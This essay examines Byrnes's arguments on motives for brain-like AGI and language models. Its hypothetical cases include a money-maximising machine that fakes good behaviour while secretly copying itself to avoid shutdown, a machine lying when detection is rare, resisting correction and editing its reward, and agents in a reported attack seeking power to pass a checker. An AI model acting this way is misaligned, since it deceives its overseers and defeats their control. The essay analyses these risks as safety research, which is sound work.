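Reinforcement makes the model reliable, which is why companies pay for it, but imitation did most of the work of finding the solution.

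By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that models trained by reinforcement could solve some problems that the original models never solved, however many attempts they made. Byrnes isn't convinced. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1²⁰, which is effectively zero. If reinforcement raises the figure for each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), although it has learned no new kind of step. This example shows only that the result could arise without new abilities. Levoso, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that because developers now use more reinforcement learning, people should be less certain that abilities come mostly from prediction, and less willing to rely on older papers. Byrnes admits that several of the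 studies he cites are out of date.

A different objection is more serious for the question of motives. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that some bits of information matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery sells has nothing to do with whether a model is safe, whereas the model's goals might take very little information to specify. In the chess program, the reward is a tiny part of the code but decides whether the program learns to win or lose. So even if imitation supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, reinforcement could still have a large effect on what the model tries to do. Byrnes mostly agreed, but added that imitation shapes goals too. He expects the kindness that models pick up from human text to become more diluted as developers use more reinforcement, but he doesn't know how fast.

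He cites the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of the third kind of bad behaviour in his table. He says a model trained to satisfy an automatic checker may do anything that makes it more likely to pass, including seeking power. One of his readers added that the agents had shared a message board, which worked as a kind of memory and turned the short-term goal of solving a task into a longer-term one.

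If METR is right about the motive, the attack needed no survival drive, only an interest in the score. The attack is still weak evidence about a bare neocortex, because these agents had learned from human text and then from rewards. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes warns against drawing conclusions about brain-like AGI from language models, or the reverse. He says that expecting the two to be alike because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

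The history of language models supports one part of his reply to Hawkins. Developers first trained these models by prediction, then added rewards because this made the models more useful. They may do the same with a machine neocortex.

### Are language models intelligent?

Hawkins could reply that none of this applies to his view, because he doesn't think such models are intelligent. In the chapter of *A Thousand Brains* called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", he argues that deep learning systems lack the kind of model of the world that the neocortex learns. On the podcast he said people build such a model mainly through movement, although they can also learn some things from books.

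That was in 2021, and the claim is harder to defend now. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever reach general intelligence, but he thinks they do best at work such as debugging software, where they can draw on what people have written and also test the results. Making a change and seeing what happens is close to the way Hawkins says people learn. In the discussion of his July essay, Byrnes also mentions mathematical results that language models recently produced and mathematicians have been studying, including one on the unit distance conjecture in geometry.

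Hawkins could answer that the models got most of this knowledge from people. Byrnes says that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand such results using concepts they already have, whereas 72 hours of training took AlphaZero far beyond centuries of human chess knowledge. Hawkins could also point out that a language model doesn't keep learning from experience as an animal does. Byrnes thinks such models will never match people at working things out over long periods, though he doesn't defend this opinion. But by Hawkins's own definition, intelligence comes in degrees, and a system that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle by acting has learned at least a partial model of it.

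If Hawkins maintains that language models aren't intelligent, he can't use their good behaviour as evidence that intelligence is safe. If he accepts that they are intelligent, he can still say that their goals came from outside, from human writers and from the rewards companies chose. But since no one designed Sydney to be jealous, he would have to give up the claim that machines acquire motives only when designers deliberately add them.

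## What motives could be built into a brain-like machine?

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical machine with general human-level abilities that learns and thinks much as the brain does. It would need a reward function before it could do anything useful. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without knowing their rules in advance. If MuZero's reward were always 0, it would act at random forever.

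He thinks choosing the reward function would be the developers' best chance to influence what such a machine wants, but that researchers have neglected this choice. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximize the reward.

### Three kinds of drive

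In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the drives a machine could have into those any general learner needs, other human drives, and those programmers invent.

A general learner probably needs curiosity. A machine that starts with no knowledge can't work out that exploring would be useful, so something has to make exploration rewarding in itself. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because the machine could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborns seem innately drawn to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects a machine to need a similar push toward people, language or technology. Programmers could provide part of that push with software that recognises human speech, which is easy to build today.

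Even these drives are risky. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes imagines a machine so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He thinks programmers could switch curiosity off once the machine knew enough, because by then it would look for information to achieve its other goals. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on machines that were already trying to deceive them.

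The other human drives include hunger, disgust, awe, fear of spiders and the social drives. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the social ones, since some sociopaths understand science, make elaborate plans and can answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. This is good evidence that a machine could be intelligent without compassion, but weaker evidence that it could be intelligent without any social drives, because he thinks sociopaths still have some. For example, they are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

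Designers could give a brain-like machine drives unlike any animal's. Byrnes's examples are drives to increase a company's bank balance, to invent a better solar cell, and to do whatever a supervisor wants, although nobody knows how to code the last one.

Byrnes expects developers to combine an artificial cortex with curiosity and an invented drive, because this is the quickest way to get impressive results. The human social drives are poorly understood, and a machine can be intelligent without them. His guess about how developers will behave may be too gloomy. Astera, which is trying to build brain-like AGI, employs him and a few others to work on safety, although he says his colleagues don't all agree with him about the risk of human extinction.

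### From a rising bank balance to a catastrophe

In an earlier essay, *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes called a reward for a growing bank balance "not even superficially safe". He still thinks that a programmer who had to build a money-making machine would write such a reward, and that it would work for a while. The following version of that reward uses invented numbers.

Suppose a company's machine gets a reward of 1 for every dollar added to the company's account. At first it isn't very capable. It learns to remind customers about unpaid bills, which brings in 2,000 dollars, and the company is pleased. Then it learns to apply for loans. A loan of 50,000 dollars earns 25 times as much reward as the reminders did but leaves the company no richer.

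This is specification gaming, or outer misalignment, in which a reward function gives high rewards for behaviour its programmers didn't want. It is common in much simpler systems. For example, one program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely.

The programmers can turn the machine off, subtract debts from the reward and start again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", and he thinks it explains why reinforcement learning produces so many good results even though reward functions are often wrong. The loop would stop working once the machine could plan around the programmers. Suppose it finds a way to break into the bank's website and add a million dollars. If it does so today, there is a 90 percent chance that the programmers will notice, reverse the change and reprogram it. The expected gain is

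0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000.

If it first behaves well for six months while secretly copying itself to other computers, the chance that anyone can stop it falls to 10 percent, and the expected gain is

0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000.

The programmers would see six months of good results and have no reason to change anything.

A better reward function wouldn't be enough, because the machine chooses its plans using a learned value function. Suppose the reward depends on real profit, but during training profit always rises when the figure on an accounting screen does. The machine could come to value the profit, the figure or the reward signal, since all three fit its experience. If it values the figure and later discovers how to change it directly, it may do that instead of earning money. This is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, in which learned values match the rewards during training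 but lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The reward function would normally correct the machine's values afterwards, but that would be too late if the machine had already edited the reward function.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes finds the clearest examples of goal misgeneralization in people. Many people refuse addictive drugs that their innate reward function would rate highly. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward function to match their learned values. Most people would admire this, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find that it no longer controlled the agent.

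Honesty is especially hard to reward. A penalty for lying sounds better than a penalty for getting caught, but in practice they are the same, because the programmers can't penalise a lie that nobody detects. Suppose a successful lie earns 2 and a detected lie costs 10. If people detect half of the machine's lies, each lie is worth

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4

on average, so the machine learns to tell the truth. If it becomes so good at lying that people detect only one lie in twenty, the average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4, and lying pays.

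Byrnes believes any reward function based only on visible behaviour and its results will eventually produce a machine that pretends to cooperate, though he admits this is a bold claim. If he is right, a safer reward would have to depend partly on what the machine is thinking. He thinks human social drives work this way, since someone can feel a burst of pleasure an hour after a conversation, when they realise a confusing remark was a compliment.

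### Fixed, adjustable and complicated motives

In 2022 LeCun proposed a machine with a fixed intrinsic cost, which plays the part of innate drives, and a critic trained to predict future costs. Fixing the cost would keep the machine's basic drives the same however much it learned. But as with the bank machine, engineers could still write a cost that measures the wrong thing, and the critic could misjudge a plan unlike any it had seen. Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", but credits him with having a proposal at all, which he says most researchers in the field don't.

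The makers could instead keep adjusting the machine's motives as it learns, for example by having people label its actions as good or bad. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma for this approach. If the labelling continues, the machine learns to satisfy the labels themselves, and new technology will eventually create situations where they no longer match what the makers intended. If the labelling stops, the earlier lessons may lose their meaning as the machine's understanding changes. A machine trained to do what its owner wants might at first assume that the owner has one consistent set of wishes. Once it learns that people's wishes conflict and vary with the situation, it is unclear what its goal refers to. Byrnes tentatively prefers to keep updating, because human values also keep changing with experience.

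This approach also needs the machine's cooperation, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Early in training the machine isn't competent enough to interfere, but by the time it can, it must want its makers to keep correcting it. If they could read its thoughts, they could check whether it wants this, but Byrnes doubts they could keep up. The machine might have millions of learned concepts that change as it runs, and a company that kept pausing to study them would fall behind one that didn't.

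Chen and Macosko suggest that engineers use objectives that are too simple, which makes it harder to give a machine the motives its makers intend (the alignment problem). Their catalogues show many kinds of cells in the brain's steering subsystem, whereas an artificial learner often has a single score to maximise.

More objectives would help with failures that programmers could foresee. The bank machine would do less harm if it also lost reward for taking on debt or breaking the law. But a hundred rewards for visible behaviour could all miss the same well-hidden lie. Some parts of the steering subsystem, such as the circuits for swallowing, have nothing to do with kindness. Byrnes thinks the part of the human reward function that leads to good values is fairly simple. If so, finding the right objective matters more than having many objectives.

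| Design | Hardwired | Learned | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's fixed cost | The intrinsic cost | A model of the world and the critic's predictions | The cost measures the wrong thing, or the critic misjudges a new plan |
| Motives adjusted during learning | A first reward function and a way to correct it | Values that follow the corrections | The machine games the corrections or resists them |
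| Many specific objectives | A large set of rewards | Values that combine them | The rewards share a gap that nobody foresaw |
| Human-like social drives | Detectors for people, and rewards for sympathy and approval | Ideas about people, pride and social norms | The wrong beings count, or good conduct breaks down when the machine gains power |

### Sympathy without approval

Byrnes mostly researches the last of these designs. His July 2026 notes present much of the argument as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, because he hasn't settled many of the questions.

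He would give a machine both sympathy reward and approval reward but leave out spite, by writing its code to treat everyone as a friend. The machine could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But a machine that never felt spite might be worse at recognising it in people, so it might need a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

A powerful machine with only sympathy reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, whether or not they agreed. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin, or killing everyone and filling the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. He doesn't consider this the worst possible future, but he rejects it and thinks the vast majority of people would too. He wants people to be free to go on living ordinary lives or to change themselves radically.

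Approval reward works against forced bliss. Most people would be horrified by forced bliss, so a machine that cared about their opinion would have a reason to respect their wishes. Byrnes also hopes that such a machine would come to take pride in being honest or helpful, as people do.

### Who would count as a person?

A machine with social drives could care about too few things or too many. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources trying to keep teddy bears comfortable.

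Innate detectors for other people determine whom we sympathize with in clear cases, but culture and motivation affect the rest. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an article, or because their friends do. A machine with a sympathy reward could also learn, as people do, to ignore those who are suffering.

Byrnes has speculated that adults in the ancient Near East once responded to realistic statues as if they were alive, which would explain why they fed and dressed their idols. He thinks this changed gradually between roughly 1300 and 800 BC. If he is right, culture alone can greatly change what triggers social feelings, so a machine whose detectors worked well in the laboratory might still stop caring about people.

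Byrnes would build the detectors with ordinary software for recognising faces and speech. He is inclined to tune them to people and not to animals, and to rely on people's own wish for animals to be treated well. Animals would then be no better protected than people wanted, and he claims only that people mostly want animals to be treated well when they don't have to give anything up for it.

### A machine that nobody could catch

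Byrnes's pessimist argues that approval reward encourages cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can catch one another misbehaving, but would fail in a machine far more powerful than its makers. Such a machine could tell lies that nobody would detect. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so they could admire it even more. Humans also tend to behave badly or erratically when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

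The optimist answers that approval reward also leads to pride, which doesn't depend on getting caught. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's critics might dispute this, and even if they're wrong, Lee couldn't rewrite his citizens' brains.

Byrnes's better argument comes from examining his own honesty. He fears getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. Although his fear of getting caught seems to support the pessimist, he would worry less about such lies and more about public disagreement if he mainly feared disapproval. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that such a motive could survive an extreme gap in power if its designers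 set it up properly.

One person's introspection is weak evidence for a claim about superhuman machines. It shows that approval reward can produce more than a fear of getting caught, but not how to make a machine develop the better motive.

### Can aims about outcomes crowd out honesty?

Sympathy reward makes a machine care about results, while pride mostly makes it care about how it behaves. A machine with both might find a way to force bliss on people without ever breaking a social norm, for example by gradually changing the norms until people approved.

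The optimist replies that a machine proud of respecting people would notice that it was doing this and stop. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, the optimist argues, but a single powerful machine could plan ahead. The pessimist objects that the optimist wants a proud machine to ignore results when that keeps it from being ruthless, but to consider long-term results when that protects the future. The optimist answers that a person's idea of the sort of life they are leading can include both how they act now and the future they are helping to create.

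*Reward Function Design* includes a simpler example of mixed motives. A machine that wants to make paperclips scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and whether humans will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because a machine that scored human control only at the end of the plan could seize power, make its paperclips and then hand power back.

Mixed motives have to be balanced. The optimist argues that overwhelmingly strong sympathy would lead to forced bliss and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. To see how this might go, let s be the strength of sympathy, and let the machine score each plan as

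score = s × pleasure + approval.

Suppose ordinary life has a pleasure of 6 and an approval of 5, while forced bliss has a pleasure of 10 and an approval of −8. If the weight on pleasure, s, is 1, ordinary life scores 11 and forced bliss scores 2. Forced bliss scores higher only if 10s − 8 is greater than 6s + 5, which happens when s is above 3.25.

But these numbers depend on what the machine can do. If new technology let it produce a pleasure of 1,000, the machine would prefer forced bliss whenever s was above about 0.013. A setting that was safe during testing could therefore become dangerous later, unless the machine's aversion to disapproval grew too. Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, but he admits he doesn't know the right setting.

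### A truth-seeking adviser

To build such a machine, programmers would first need a way for the reward function to recognise the machine's own concepts of human feelings. They could give it human-like emotions and copy the brain's method, or let it observe people and then look inside it for the relevant concepts. Byrnes leans toward the second.

The machine would also need suitable experience. Watching videos of people could give it sympathy reward, but approval reward requires people to respond to the machine itself, for instance by saying "great!" when it solves a problem. Its makers could choose whose approval it valued, which parents cannot do for their teenagers.

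A built-in desire for approval wouldn't be enough to make the machine honest. If it wants approval from someone called Hugh, it will learn what makes Hugh approve. Hugh approves when the machine seems honest, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

Byrnes therefore prefers to start with something the machine enjoys for its own sake. In his example, a man could become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine. In the second case, the man comes to admire other people who love wine, and then becomes proud of being like them. Similarly, a machine that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks his own honesty developed this way. He admits that the idea may appeal to him because it is familiar, and he is unsure how some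 of the steps work.

He tentatively prefers to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read books and websites but not change them. It would think about how to protect the world from dangerous AI, then discuss the options with people. He chose this task because he assumes that, by the time anyone asks for his advice, other groups will be at most a year or two from building similar machines. A machine that safely cured cancer would not stop another group from building a ruthless one.

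Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. The machine might give bad advice, or people might ignore good advice because it called for something drastic. They might trust it more if it had already done well at forecasting or mathematics. Being very persuasive would also help, but would make a mistaken or dishonest machine more dangerous. The machine would do its job badly if it cared too little about the future, but might escape and act on its own if it cared too much.

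He considers an obedient assistant worse because it would tend to flatter its users, and because few of them would ask it to work on this problem. A machine that acted on its own would be more likely to stop a ruthless rival, but then the future would depend entirely on what that machine considered good.

One of Byrnes's readers recommended risk-averse machines instead, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Suppose a machine values an amount of resources x at

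u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10).

A guaranteed payment of 20 units is worth 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86. An attempt to take over the world with an 80 percent chance of gaining a million units, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The machine would therefore take the payment, whatever it wanted the resources for.

This could work well for tasks that people can check. Byrnes replied that they can't check advice about stopping a ruthless AI until it is too late. If they reward advice that sounds good, they will get advice that sounds good but may not work. A machine that feared a ruthless rival might also decide it would be safer to escape and deal with the rival itself.

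### Are people a good model?

People with ordinary social drives have started wars and kept slaves, so copying those drives may seem reckless. Byrnes agrees that engineers shouldn't copy them exactly. He also points out that human drives normally operate in a human body and culture, and could have different effects in a machine.

His main defence is that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well, and if humans can't, we are doomed anyway. But humans may manage it only because no one person is vastly more powerful than everyone else. A single superhuman machine with the same motives would lack that restraint.

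He also notes that people vary a great deal, and he hopes to learn how genes lead to different personalities so that engineers can imitate the better ones. But they may not be able to pick out only the good traits. In his theory, approval reward produces both honest pride and the craving for status, so removing it to eliminate the craving would also eliminate the pride. Engineers would instead have to control what the machine learned to be proud of, and he has only a rough idea of how to do that.

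### Is this the right machine to plan for?

If Byrnes is right that language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, their developers may have more influence through the text they choose than through rewards. In *The technical alignment problem*, he accepts that imitating people may help these models follow instructions sensibly. For example, a chatbot asked to remove the memory leaks from a program usually won't delete all the code. But he argues that a brain-like machine would not learn by this kind of imitation, so its developers couldn't rely on the same benefit.

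His reply defends reward function design for brain-like machines, but it doesn't show that the subject matters for language models. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thinks the subject does matter for them. In the reader's view, learning to predict text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning then selects among them. Few researchers have studied how different rewards would change that selection.

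Perhaps nobody will ever build brain-like AGI, either because it is too difficult or because other systems make it unnecessary. Byrnes guesses that it will arrive in superintelligent form in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take less time or more. He argues that language models can't do some things that people can, such as starting a company and running it for years without help.

He also says that a person can learn to drive in about a week, whereas teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. A reader objected that new drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people have spent more than a century adapting cars and roads to human abilities. The objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that language models will be enough.

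In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes makes the more cautious argument that people should prepare for any plausible path to AGI. This argument holds even if brain-like AGI is unlikely, as long as it is possible, could be dangerous, and would take years of research to prepare for. It justifies some work on the motives of brain-like machines, but how much depends on how likely such machines are and on what else the same researchers could do to make existing systems safer.
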